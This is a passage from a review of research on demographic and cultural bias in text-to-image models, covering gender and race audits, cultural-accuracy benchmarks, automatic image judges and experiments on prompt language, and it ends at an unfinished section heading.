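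Gupta and Brown's audit is useful because it used the same prompts for four versions of Stable Diffusion. It covered 20 occupations, half male-dominated and half female-dominated, and 8,000 images. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in version 3 Medium. In SDXL, 31% of hair stylists were women, compared with 92% of hair stylists in the US workforce. Version 3 Medium, the newest, had the lowest share of men overall, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

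They also report that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men 68.5% of the time for five heavily stereotyped jobs, compared with 84.5% for the open models. The 68.5% figure needs checking, because this test had only 100 images and so could only give a whole-number percentage.

Recent audits often examine images of doctors, and the results vary by specialty. *Seeing Is Believing?* found that 82% of specialty doctors drawn by two AI platforms were men, compared with 47% in England's National Health Service. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* found that 69% of the AI-generated ophthalmologists were men, slightly below the 73% among US ophthalmologists. Compared with an even split between men and women, both sets of images would look strongly male.

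For race, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, looked beyond jobs. They asked three models for people with particular occupations, home towns and surnames, such as "a person from Baltimore", and compared the results with US census data. Each model produced 100 images for each of 150 prompts. The team summarised the differences as a total variation distance:

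TVD = ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

The sum runs over all racial groups, where *p* is a group's share of the images and *q* is its share in the census. The result is the proportion of images that would need a different label to match the census. It averaged 0.31 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and for the open model Flux Schnell, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

All three models generated too few Black people compared with the census. Imagen 4 Fast generated only 172 in about 15,000 images, and it never reached the census figure for any prompt where that figure was above 5%. Stable Diffusion's images were furthest from the census but had the darkest and most varied skin tones. Part of that gap came from the many Asian people it generated, which would be a smaller error if the images were compared with the world population.

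### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI published its own audit in the March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generation. The company generated 20 images for each prompt, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and compared the new system with DALL-E 3. The table shows the results for pictures of individuals.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
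| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

Racial variety improved much more than gender variety. The entropy figure shows that the gender problem was worse than the 79% suggests. A single set of images with 79% men would have an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI's figure is only 0.27, presumably because it averaged the entropy of each prompt. If every prompt had a 79% chance of producing a man, about 99% of prompts would produce both genders in 20 tries. Only 46% did, and the rest produced the same gender all 20 times.

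The last two rows of the table use a lenient measure, which counts a prompt as varied whether it produces 19 men and one woman or ten of each. OpenAI notes that generating more images improves the score. Pictures of groups did better. The people in them were 56% men, and every prompt produced both genders.

OpenAI also checked whether its system adds variety where it doesn't belong, as in a picture of the American Founding Fathers. GPT-4o showed the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. Without a check like this, a developer could raise its diversity scores by making historical pictures inaccurate.

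These results are hard to reconcile with Balestri's, in which a later OpenAI model drew white people 97% of the time. But OpenAI's prompts included occupations and moods, and the two audits may have labelled race differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that the newer model got worse. OpenAI could settle this by repeating its test, but neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its card for version 2.5 has figures on who appears in the images.

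### Assigning gender and race to faces

Many researchers object to software that predicts gender from a face, because it can misgender people and treats gender as something visible. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) argues that generated images are different because they show no real person to misgender. But the labels can reinforce the idea that women and men should look a certain way, and software with only two labels can never classify anyone as non-binary.

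Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid such labels. They generated 2,040 images from prompts that named a gender and ethnicity, and used software to sort them into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then checked which cluster each picture of a worker most resembled. About 40% of these pictures fell into one cluster, made up mostly of images from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender.

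This method avoids labelling individual faces, but it depends on how the models draw a woman when prompted for one. If they nearly always give women long hair, a short-haired female surgeon may be placed in a cluster of men.

Errors in gender labels are probably too small to explain the main findings. In Gupta and Brown's study, one author checked 50 images by hand, and DeepFace's labels matched for 48 of them. If DeepFace mislabelled 4% of men and 4% of women, a true share of 80% men would be measured as 77.6%. Errors matter more for rare groups. If 1% of images show Black people and the software mislabels 1% of the rest as Black, the measured share roughly doubles.

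Race is harder to label consistently. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort faces into racial groups, and two team members labelled 300 of the images. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category it was only 0.46. Gemini often chose "Hispanic" for faces that the people considered white, so the audit may understate how many white people the models generate.

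Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but makeup can distort the result. The people in Balestri's Gemini images had darker skin on average than those in the GPT images, although DeepFace labelled nearly everyone in both sets as white. Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush on their cheeks, and the skin-tone measurement included the blush, so makeup may explain some of the difference between the two systems.

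### Whether models exaggerate their training data

Comparing generated images with the workforce doesn't show where a skew comes from. Seshadri and colleagues compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the photographs and captions it was trained on, using 62 occupations. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. Across all occupations, the model seemed to exaggerate imbalances by 12.57 points.

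Much of this came from comparing prompts that never mentioned gender with training captions, about 60% of which did. The captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. A fairer comparison for the prompt "engineer" is with training pictures whose captions don't mention gender, and only about 10% of those showed women.

| Training images used for comparison | Apparent exaggeration |
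|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded like the prompts that don't mention gender | 4.35 points |

When Seshadri and colleagues used the captions themselves as prompts, the exaggeration fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the problem, because many of the captions specified a gender. For captions that didn't, the exaggeration was 2.05 points.

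The model therefore seems to copy its training data more closely than the first comparison suggested. But someone who types "engineer" still gets women only 10% of the time, and the finding doesn't affect comparisons with the workforce. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on systems such as GPT Image or Gemini unless the companies release their training data.

### What a head count leaves out

A set of images with equal numbers of women and men can still portray them differently, which a count would not show. Ghosh and Caliskan noticed this by accident, when Stable Diffusion's filter flagged some pictures as unsuitable and replaced them with black squares. They ran the images through a detector of sexual content, which gave average scores of 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women.

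Counts can also hide who is shown in charge. A picture of three women and three men would pass most audits even if every woman were assisting a man. For *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, two anaesthetists rated 4,400 images of staff in their field, made by four systems including Midjourney and Gemini. Men made up 68.5% of the people overall but up to 90% of those in leadership roles.

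Pose and layout need a different comparison, so *Strike a POSE* (2026) pairs pictures of a woman and a man in the same occupation and scores how much their structure differs. It also scores same-gender pairs, because two pictures from one prompt will differ by chance. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) studied attractiveness by sending 27 systems, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, prompts that specified each person's sex, job and ethnicity or nationality. Because the researchers set the numbers of women and men, any bias had to appear in how the people looked.

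Some audits deliberately exclude details such as clothes, activities and surroundings. Mucher and colleagues asked for ID-style portraits with a neutral expression and a plain background, which makes faces easier to label but rules out any findings about those details. They did measure how alike the faces were. In Imagen 4 Fast's images, the darkest-skinned faces had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for faces with somewhat lighter skin. This gap suggests that a model can generate more dark-skinned people without generating many different faces, though the size of the gap is uncertain because only 40 images fell into the darkest group.

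## Benchmarks of cultural accuracy and cultural defaults in images

Head counts describe only the people in a picture. Researchers who study how image models depict cultures also look at things such as houses and food. Their tests check which country a picture resembles when the prompt names none, whether a picture of a named culture looks right to people who know it, and how much pictures of the same culture vary.

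A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 for photos of a house in Egypt, and 99% of the houses were made of stone. An Egyptian might well accept any one of these pictures, so the images could pass a test of accuracy, but as a set they fail a test of variety. They don't show what the model draws by default, because the prompt names a country.

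### Which country a model draws by default

The best-known study of cultural defaults, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023), is now dated because it used DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated pictures of ten common things, including a house, a wedding and a kitchen, and named a country in half of the prompts. They then asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each picture matched what they saw around them.

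| Raters' country | No country in the prompt | Raters' country in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| All 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

India ranked second, which does not fit a simple Western default. Ratings for prompts without a country correlated with population (0.64) but not with income per person (−0.03). The sample was uneven, with South Africa as the only African country and no participants from China.

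Raters in some countries may be more generous than raters in others. The last column avoids this problem because the same people rated both kinds of picture. Adding "United States" to the prompt made the pictures only slightly more American, the smallest gain of any country. However, one of the ten things was a flag, which can match only one country. If the models drew American flags, that alone could raise the US average by up to 0.4 points over the other countries' averages.

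In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues tested five newer open models on 36 subjects, such as houses, snacks and farmers. Their prompts named China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria, the United States or no country. They sorted each model's pictures into groups of similar images and compared how two countries' pictures were spread across the groups:

h = 2*c*(1 − *J*) ÷ (*c* + 1 − *J*)

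Here *c* is the cosine similarity between the two countries' lists of group shares, and *J* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the lists are identical. A score of 1 means the two sets of pictures are spread across the groups in the same way. Pictures for the United States and pictures with no country named scored 0.892, the highest of any pair. China and South Korea scored 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.864.

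The US was the only Western country in this test, so the result cannot distinguish an American default from a generally Western one. Urman and colleagues' rewritten prompts differed least from the default for the US and more for Finland, which fits an American default better. In all five models, the US and no-country pictures also looked more modern than traditional. Among the other countries, only Kenya's pictures leaned clearly towards the traditional, and only in one model.

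Seo and colleagues also ran a small audit of 12 occupations, generating ten pictures of each with every image model. Besides the athletes and nurses mentioned earlier, the chief executives, software developers, police officers and presidents were mostly men, while the fashion models, hairdressers and librarians were mostly women. Only teachers were close to even, and light skin dominated most occupations. With 50 pictures per occupation, the audit can detect only large skews. Some of its "neutral" prompts may also have suggested a gender, since those for fashion models mentioned makeup and jewellery.

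### Whether a named culture looks right

ViSAGe (Jha and colleagues, 2024) looks for stereotypes in one model's pictures of people from 135 countries. However, a picture without stereotypes can still show the wrong food. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) note in *CULTURALFRAMES* that ViSAGe flags stereotyped and offensive images but does not measure whether a picture matches what local people expect.

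*Beyond Aesthetics*, by Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, introduced another benchmark in 2024, CUBE, based on a collection of things that a model ought to know. The team started with general entries, such as "dish", in the public database Wikidata. A program followed links from these to more specific entries, up to four steps away, and kept those with a country attached. GPT-4 Turbo removed errors, and GPT-4 added popular items that were missing. The resulting collection had about 300,000 items from eight countries. The team then chose 1,000 of the better-known dishes, landmarks, artworks and items of clothing, using local Google results as a guide to popularity.

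Raters in each country then scored how well the pictures matched the items. Google's Imagen 2 averaged 4.0 out of 5 for French landmarks and 3.8 for American ones, but 1.9 for Brazilian food and 2.1 for Nigerian art. Many of the scores, but not all, fit Kannen and colleagues' conclusion that models do worse on the Global South. Japanese landmarks scored 2.2, below Turkish ones at 3.6. Japanese raters also gave low marks for realism, so they may have been stricter than raters elsewhere, or the model may have drawn Japan badly.

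*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) presents CultDiff, a benchmark covering 50 landmarks, 50 items of clothing and 50 foods from each of ten countries, including Ethiopia, Azerbaijan, China and the United States. Three people per country rated how closely each generated picture resembled three real photographs shown beside it, and how well it matched its description. For the open model FLUX.1, the US and UK had the highest description scores in all three categories. Ethiopian clothing averaged 1.54 out of 5 and South Korean food 1.55.

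The abstract says that models fail especially on underrepresented countries, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference between overrepresented and underrepresented countries was not statistically significant. The study ranked countries by overall similarity nine times, once for each model and category. China, which it classes as overrepresented, came last in four rankings, and Azerbaijan, which it classes as underrepresented, came first in one. With three raters per country, one strict rater can move a country several places.

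Testing models on well-known items may also make them look more competent than they are. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) includes 300 items from 64 countries, and many of the items rarely appear in training data. One is banku, which the benchmark classes as a Ghanaian dumpling. A model given only the name drew a bank, and when the prompt added "Ghana", it drew a man. When the prompt also said that banku is a type of dumpling, the model drew a dumpling, but one that a Ghanaian would recognise as generic. DALL-E 3 failed to draw pottery when asked for a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, even when the prompt named the country.

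Newer image models make better-looking pictures but show little more cultural knowledge. In an online contest where people choose between pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat the much older version 1.5 about 93% of the time. But when Rege and colleagues asked raters how likely each picture was to be found in their country, the newer model averaged 2.99 out of 5 and the older one 2.72.

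### Stated and unstated expectations

The CulturalFrames benchmark also covers how people behave. Nayak and colleagues built it around greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. They started with statements from Cultural Atlas, an educational resource based on community interviews. One statement is that Indians expect people to greet the eldest person first. GPT-4o turned such statements into short prompts, including one for an image of grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet at a temple. GPT-4o and Gemini discarded unsuitable prompts, and three people who knew the culture voted on the rest, leaving 983 prompts.

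Four models each generated one image per prompt. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly because of its rules against depicting children, and OpenAI's GPT-Image refused five, which left 3,637 images. Three raters from the relevant country scored how well each image matched its prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explained any score below 1.

The raters separated explicit expectations, which the prompt states, from implicit ones, which depend on cultural knowledge. For example, a prompt for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding explicitly requires a bride and groom, but someone who knows such weddings would also expect a sacred fire and a priest.

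Of the 10,911 ratings, 44% fell below 1. Raters blamed explicit elements alone for 50.3% of these low ratings, implicit elements alone for 31.2%, and both for 17.9%. The paper's abstract gives miss rates of 68% for explicit expectations and 49% for implicit ones, but these are percentages of the low ratings. Raters reported an explicit problem in about 30% of all ratings and an implicit one in about 22%.

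| Model | Average match with the prompt (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image | 0.85 |
| Imagen 3 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.66 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.63 |

The 44% includes partial matches, so the rate of complete failure is lower. Some explicit problems, such as a missing guest at a dinner, may have little to do with culture. But raters also often marked words like "Iranian" or "Japanese" as badly depicted. These cultural errors count as explicit because the words were in the prompt, so neither category isolates cultural knowledge.

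The kind of error differed by country. About two-thirds of comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned elements stated explicitly in the prompt, compared with about a third from Japan and Iran, where raters more often said that the image lacked a ritual, the right clothes or a local setting. Making a model follow prompts more closely would therefore help Polish users more than Iranian ones.

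Raters from the same country often disagreed. When they judged how well a picture matched its prompt, their agreement was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They rated between 10% and 16% of each model's pictures as stereotypical, but they saw only one picture per model and prompt, so they could not tell whether the model would produce the same scene every time.

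### How much the pictures vary

To measure variety, researchers can calculate how many different kinds of picture a set effectively contains:

effective number = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of pictures of kind *i*. The sum is the entropy used in the head counts, but not divided to fit a scale from 0 to 1. If half the houses are brick and half are stone, the effective number of materials is 2. If 99% are stone and 1% are brick, it is 1.06.

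Kannen and colleagues used a version of this measure, the Vendi score, on prompts that named no country, such as "Image of tourist landmarks". They generated eight pictures at a time and used software to match each one to the closest item in CUBE, and so to that item's country. Imagen 2's country score, divided by eight, was 0.59 for food and 0.50 for landmarks, or about 4.7 and 4 effective countries.

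Kannen and colleagues then multiplied the variety score by an automatic rating of picture quality, which reduced the score for food to 0.15. They treat such low scores as evidence that models fall far short of the world's diversity. But the variety scores are more informative on their own. The quality ratings averaged only 0.21 to 0.34, so even eight pictures from eight countries would have had a combined score of about 0.34 at most.

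Variety and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in CUBE (0.016). Rege and colleagues found that more varied pictures tended to receive lower ratings for cultural representativeness, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.22 for two newer models. Their measure tracks how much pictures of one item change as the prompt gives more information. If pictures of the dish banku change from a bank to a dumpling, the measure counts the change as variety, even though it shows that the model had not learned what the dish is.

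*GeoDiv* is the largest of these studies, with 160,000 pictures generated by four open models, showing ten kinds of object in 16 countries. Besides counting materials and backgrounds, Basu, Singh and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how wealthy and well maintained each scene looked. India, Nigeria and Colombia scored lowest, while the US, UK and Japan scored highest. Across the models, 77% of the cars pictured in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those pictured in the US were on paved ones. FLUX.1 produced wealthy, well-kept scenes but with little variety.

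These scores show that the range is narrow but not how far it departs from reality, because *GeoDiv* has no real photographs for comparison. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) compares generated pictures with real photographs. The Indian cars in the generated pictures looked old and dilapidated, while the real photographs showed a wide range of cars. It found no such problem for the US.

### How automatic image judges work

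Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an automatic image judge. The most common score, CLIPScore, comes from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, *v*, and another turns a text into a list of the same length, *t*. Training brings each picture's numbers close to those of its own caption. The score depends on the angle between the two lists:

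cos(*v*, *t*) = (*v* · *t*) ÷ (|*v*| |*t*|)

CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches the words in its prompt, and a higher score means a better match. Because it considers only those words, a picture of a Hindu wedding without a sacred fire may score almost as high as one with a fire if the prompt didn't mention it. CLIPScore also reduces the whole picture to one number, which can hide a small but important mistake.

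CLIP's scores depend on the captions it was trained on. Rege and colleagues point out that a popular version was trained on LAION, a collection of web images skewed towards America and Europe. Stable Diffusion was trained on the same collection, so this version of CLIP may have the same gaps as the model it is scoring. In their tests, Stable Diffusion scored especially well with this version of CLIP.

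A vision-language judge is a language model that also accepts pictures. Some methods, such as TIFA, turn the prompt into questions and have the model answer them from the picture, which again leaves out anything the prompt does not state. Others, such as VIEScore, prompt a model like GPT-4o to give a score and a reason. Such a judge could detect the missing fire, but only if it has learned that a fire belongs there.

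The table compares several judges with human raters, using rank correlations. A range covers several image models or ways of comparing pictures.

| Automatic judge | What people rated | Correlation with people | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wealth visible in the picture | 0.76 | *GeoDiv* |
| UnifiedReward | Match with a cultural prompt | 0.31 | Nayak and colleagues |
| VIEScore with GPT-4o | Match with a cultural prompt | 0.30 | Nayak and colleagues |
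| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Whether the picture could be from their country | 0.17–0.27 | Rege and colleagues |
| Similarity to real photos | Whether the picture could be from their country | 0.17–0.27 | Rege and colleagues |
| CultDiff-S, trained on human ratings | Similarity to real photos | 0.18 | Bayramli and colleagues |

Judges do much better on features that anyone can see. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer as people to 86% of *GeoDiv*'s questions about visible details, such as the type of road. The researchers kept these questions general so that answering them took little local knowledge.

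The low correlations for culture partly reflect disagreement among people. In CulturalFrames, human raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.38, and the best automated judges came fairly close to that. The judges' explanations were much less convincing. Nayak and colleagues had four language models rate how well VIEScore's explanations matched the raters' complaints, and the average was 2.19 out of 5. In *CuRe*, Gemini praised a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival, for details that were actually Chinese.

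Giving GPT-4o the same guidelines as the human raters raised its correlation with them only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. Training another model on human preferences raised its correlation more, from 0.17 to 0.31, even though the training data did not focus on culture.

Models seem to misjudge cultural behaviour in images mainly because they lack cultural knowledge, not because they misread the image. *NormViz* (2026) tested whether models could tell if the behaviour in a picture was appropriate in a given culture. The models still made many mistakes when they were given a written description of the behaviour. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) tries to address this by training a judge model specifically on unstated cultural expectations.

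Automatic judges also have trouble with pictures from newer systems. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) used a judge that chose between three answers about what a picture showed. It agreed with human labels about 67–73% of the time, depending on which system made the pictures (GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2 or two versions of Google's Nano Banana). The questions were about social bias, and cultural details may be harder to judge. Some systems check their pictures before showing them to the user, but *Banana100* (2026) found that Nano Banana Pro usually approved its own pictures with full confidence, even when they completely failed to match the prompt.

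A weak automatic metric can make a remedy look more effective than it is. Nayak and colleagues added missing cultural details to 200 prompts, and the average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4. No human raters checked the new images, so people from the countries depicted may have seen a smaller improvement or none.

### What happens over repeated edits

Seo and colleagues tested whether users can fix a poor picture by asking a model to edit it. They told five editing models to make generated pictures represent a subject in a particular country, such as a traditional wedding in India, and repeated the instruction five times. Seventeen experts, each judging only their own country, rated the original and the first, third and fifth edits for image quality and cultural representation. The researchers averaged the two ratings into a single score.

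The next table shows how much each score had changed by the fifth edit, averaged over the six countries.

| Editing model | CLIPScore | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | −0.7% | −3% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | +1.4% | −48% |
| HiDream-E1.1 | +1.9% | −50% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | +3.3% | −49% |
| NextStep-1-Large-Edit | −2.9% | −54% |

For four of the five models, the experts' score roughly halved while CLIPScore barely moved, and for three of those four CLIPScore rose. A developer who relied on CLIPScore would have concluded that the edits were harmless or helpful. The experts' score held steady for Stable Diffusion, the fifth model, possibly because it changed the pictures least.

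Seo and colleagues describe this decline as a loss of cultural fidelity, but the scores would fit at least as well if repeated editing simply lowered image quality. Pictures of the United States lost 54% of their score, compared with 55% for Nigeria, 20% for India and 17% for Kenya. If the models were mainly losing unfamiliar cultural details, the American pictures should have lost less than the others. An automatic score for visual appeal also fell, and it correlated more strongly with the experts' score (0.78) than CLIPScore did (0.42). Separate results for image quality and cultural representation would show how much of the loss was cultural.

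The team also built a judge that looks up Wikipedia articles, writes yes-or-no questions from them and answers the questions from the picture. The paper reports that this judge agreed with the experts on the best picture 73.8% of the time and on the worst 83.7% of the time. The paper's detailed results are lower, averaging about 48% for choosing the original as the best and 67% for choosing the fifth edit as the worst. The two sets of figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but both are above the 25% expected from guessing among four pictures.

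Two smaller experiments give more direct evidence of cultural shortcuts. In one, the models restyled a whole scene for another country. Qwen-Image-Edit often changed the colours or added symbols but left the clothes and buildings mostly unchanged. Scenes restyled for other countries often came out as drawings or paintings, while those for the US stayed photographic. These results are based on looking through examples from two models, so they do not show how often the problem occurs. In the other experiment, the models started with a plain green mannequin and added a background, a sign in the local language, food, clothes and accessories. The signs often contained gibberish, and image quality was lowest after the accessories were added.

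### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Most of these benchmarks treat each country as one culture, which is practical because databases list countries of origin and survey companies can recruit by nationality. But this hides differences within countries. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) compared pictures for "USA" with pictures for individual states and their capitals. The models could often draw distinctive scenes when the prompt named a state, but "USA" produced mostly city and suburban streets, and few deserts or rural areas. A model with an American default may therefore represent many Americans poorly too. Canadian raters in CulturalFrames complained that pictures of their country left out Indigenous people.

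Country labels also work poorly for traditions that cross borders. *CuRe* gives each item a single country, so a picture of a shared dish could count as wrong for showing a neighbour's version. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) uses broader groups, comparing generated objects with real photographs from six world regions. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a set of Arabic AI models, describes a test with 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Islamic and Arabic settings. An automatic judge scores the pictures on 12 criteria, including whether the clothing is suitably modest.

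The choice of raters matters as much as the label. Nayak and colleagues generally required raters to have been born in the country, to have spent most of their childhood there and to live there still. Such raters probably know local customs, but the requirement excludes emigrants and most immigrants, who may see the same culture differently. Averaging three raters' scores also hides their disagreements. A wedding image that one rater finds perfect and another finds completely wrong gets the same average as one that both find half right, although a developer would need to fix them in different ways. Publishing the individual ratings and the raters' explanations would keep that difference visible. Some researchers who work with the communities depicted question whether a numerical score is appropriate at all.

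## Experiments on prompt language and automatic prompt rewriting

An audit of finished images can show that a system puts pyramids behind Egyptian runners, but not why. The image generator may associate Egypt with pyramids, a language model may have added them when it rewrote the prompt, or the Arabic wording may have triggered them. These causes produce the same picture but need different remedies. For example, retraining the image generator won't help much if the rewritten prompt already includes pyramids.

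To find the cause of a bias, researchers change one step in the process and keep the rest fixed. They can translate a request into several languages, or give the same image generator both the original and the rewritten prompt. Open models suit both experiments because researchers can run them without a rewriting step.

### Gender in nine languages

For *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues built a benchmark called MAGBIG from 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. They translated English prompts into eight other languages, including Arabic, German and Korean, and had native speakers correct the translations. Five open models generated 100 portraits for each of 3,630 prompts, and software labelled the perceived gender of each face.

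In one example, a model received "doctor" in English and "Doktor" in German, with the same settings and the same starting noise. The two pictures were almost identical except for the person's gender. "Doktor" is grammatically masculine, so grammar is the obvious suspect. To test this across all the prompts, the team used a score called the mean absolute deviation:

MAD = (1/|*X*|) × Σ |*P*(*x*) − 0.5|

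Here *X* is the set of prompts and *P*(*x*) is one gender's share of the images for prompt *x*. The score is 0 if every prompt gives an even split and 0.5 if every prompt gives only one gender. With 100 images per prompt, picking the gender in each image by coin toss would give a score of about 0.04.

All five models scored well above chance in the languages they supported, but the scores had no clear link to grammatical gender. One model, MultiFusion, was much more one-sided in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine job titles. Prompts in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender, still gave skewed results. *Beyond Content* (2025) tests the effect of grammar more directly, with nouns such as the French "une sentinelle" (a guard), which is feminine even when the guard is a man.

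The word "magnifies" in the MAGBIG paper's title overstates this evidence, because bias was present in English too and changing the language could lower it as well as raise it. The score also ignores direction, so it measures how one-sided the images are but can't show whether they match a stereotype.

A low score can also mean that the model didn't understand the prompt. When a model wasn't trained on the prompt's language, its scores were close to chance because the pictures were almost random. Some of these prompts took thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces.

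### Gender-neutral prompts and their cost

Friedrich and colleagues also tried replacing gendered job titles with descriptions of the work. Instead of "an accountant", a prompt could ask for "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". These indirect prompts reduced the skew on average, but it remained large, and the benefit depended on the model and language.

Indirect prompts also made it harder to get a usable portrait. The table shows the median number of attempts each model needed to produce 100 visible faces.

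| Model | Job title | Indirect description | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFusion | 109 | 122 | 12% |
| AltDiffusion | 108 | 114 | 6% |
| Lumina 2 | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| MuLan | 105 | 118 | 12% |
| CogView4 | 100 | 106 | 6% |

The images from indirect prompts also matched the job title slightly less well, according to an automatic score based on CLIP. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the pictures were worse, because a description of someone's work tends to produce a person doing that work, with a prominent background, while a job title tends to produce a portrait. This difference is a drawback for a staff directory but could be an advantage for a magazine illustration.

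In German, the team also tested the gender star, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer. It produced slightly less skew than either the masculine title or the indirect description. But the model splits "Jurist\*in" into "Jurist", the star and the feminine ending "in", and it seems to give the star little weight. The form changed some men into women but usually not the reverse, so it may not reduce the skew for occupations that a model already draws as female.

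Explicitly feminine job titles produced almost only women, even for occupations such as firefighter. The models can therefore draw women in these jobs, but they don't do so by default.

### When language overrides the request

A request in Hindi for a picture of a German person gives the model two cultural cues, the language of the prompt and the identity it names. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested which has more influence. They combined 171 cultural identities with the words "person", "woman" and "man", and had native speakers translate the prompts into 13 languages besides English. They then generated images with seven open models.

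The researchers converted each image into a list of numbers, *e*, and compared it with two averages:

SoS = cos(sem, *e*) − cos(sur, *e*)

The average "sem" is taken over all images of the requested culture, whatever the prompt's language, and the average "sur" over all images made from prompts in that language, whatever the requested culture. A negative score means the image looks more typical of the prompt's language than of the culture the user asked for.

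Six of the seven models had small negative averages, the lowest being −0.048 for SDXL. The seventh, a multilingual model called AltDiffusion, averaged 0.05. Even AltDiffusion followed the language more closely in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which it was not trained on.

Holtermann and colleagues also report that all but one of the models had a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two languages. However, they define "strong" as the lowest quarter of the 98 combinations of model and language, so about 25 would count as strong however weak the effect was. More reassuringly, when three people chose the culture that best fitted each of 450 images, the score agreed with their majority choice 74% of the time.

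The language of the prompt also changed what the images showed. Trees appeared in more than 68% of the images that one version of Stable Diffusion generated from Finnish prompts, though the prompts asked for people from all over the world. More than 16% of AltDiffusion's images from Hindi prompts included a sari. Other results look more like errors in processing the prompt than stereotyping. For example, Kandinsky 3 often generated butterflies and dreamlike scenes from prompts in Hindi, Arabic or Amharic.

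A fixed list of stereotypes missed some of these patterns. FLUX.1's images from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the Chinese visual stereotypes on the list. Its images from Finnish prompts covered none of the Finnish ones, because the only Finnish entry was "sauna".

Holtermann and colleagues made images from intermediate layers of two models' text encoders to find out where the effect arises. The prompt's language had a weak influence in early layers and generally a stronger one in later layers. In Kandinsky 3, the influence faded again for European languages but increased for most Asian ones. This suggests that better multilingual training of the text encoder could help, though the team did not retrain one to check.

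*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to find the opposite problem, with prompts in many languages often producing culturally neutral or English-biased images. The two findings are compatible, because a Hindi prompt may be enough to put a sari on a German woman while a Hindi request for an ordinary object still produces an American-looking one.

The two studies also reflect different views of what the model should do. Shi and colleagues expect a prompt's language to bring some of its culture into the image. Holtermann and colleagues think whether it should depends on the request. For "the house of the president", the language may be a useful clue to the country, but a medieval knight should look the same in any language.

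Differences between languages can also come from uneven quality. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) uses the LingT2I benchmark, which has 33,000 prompts in ten languages and tests both the content of pictures and the text written inside them. Performance was unequal across languages, with trade-offs between the qualities measured, and the results also showed patterns linked to each language's culture.

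### Separating language from place

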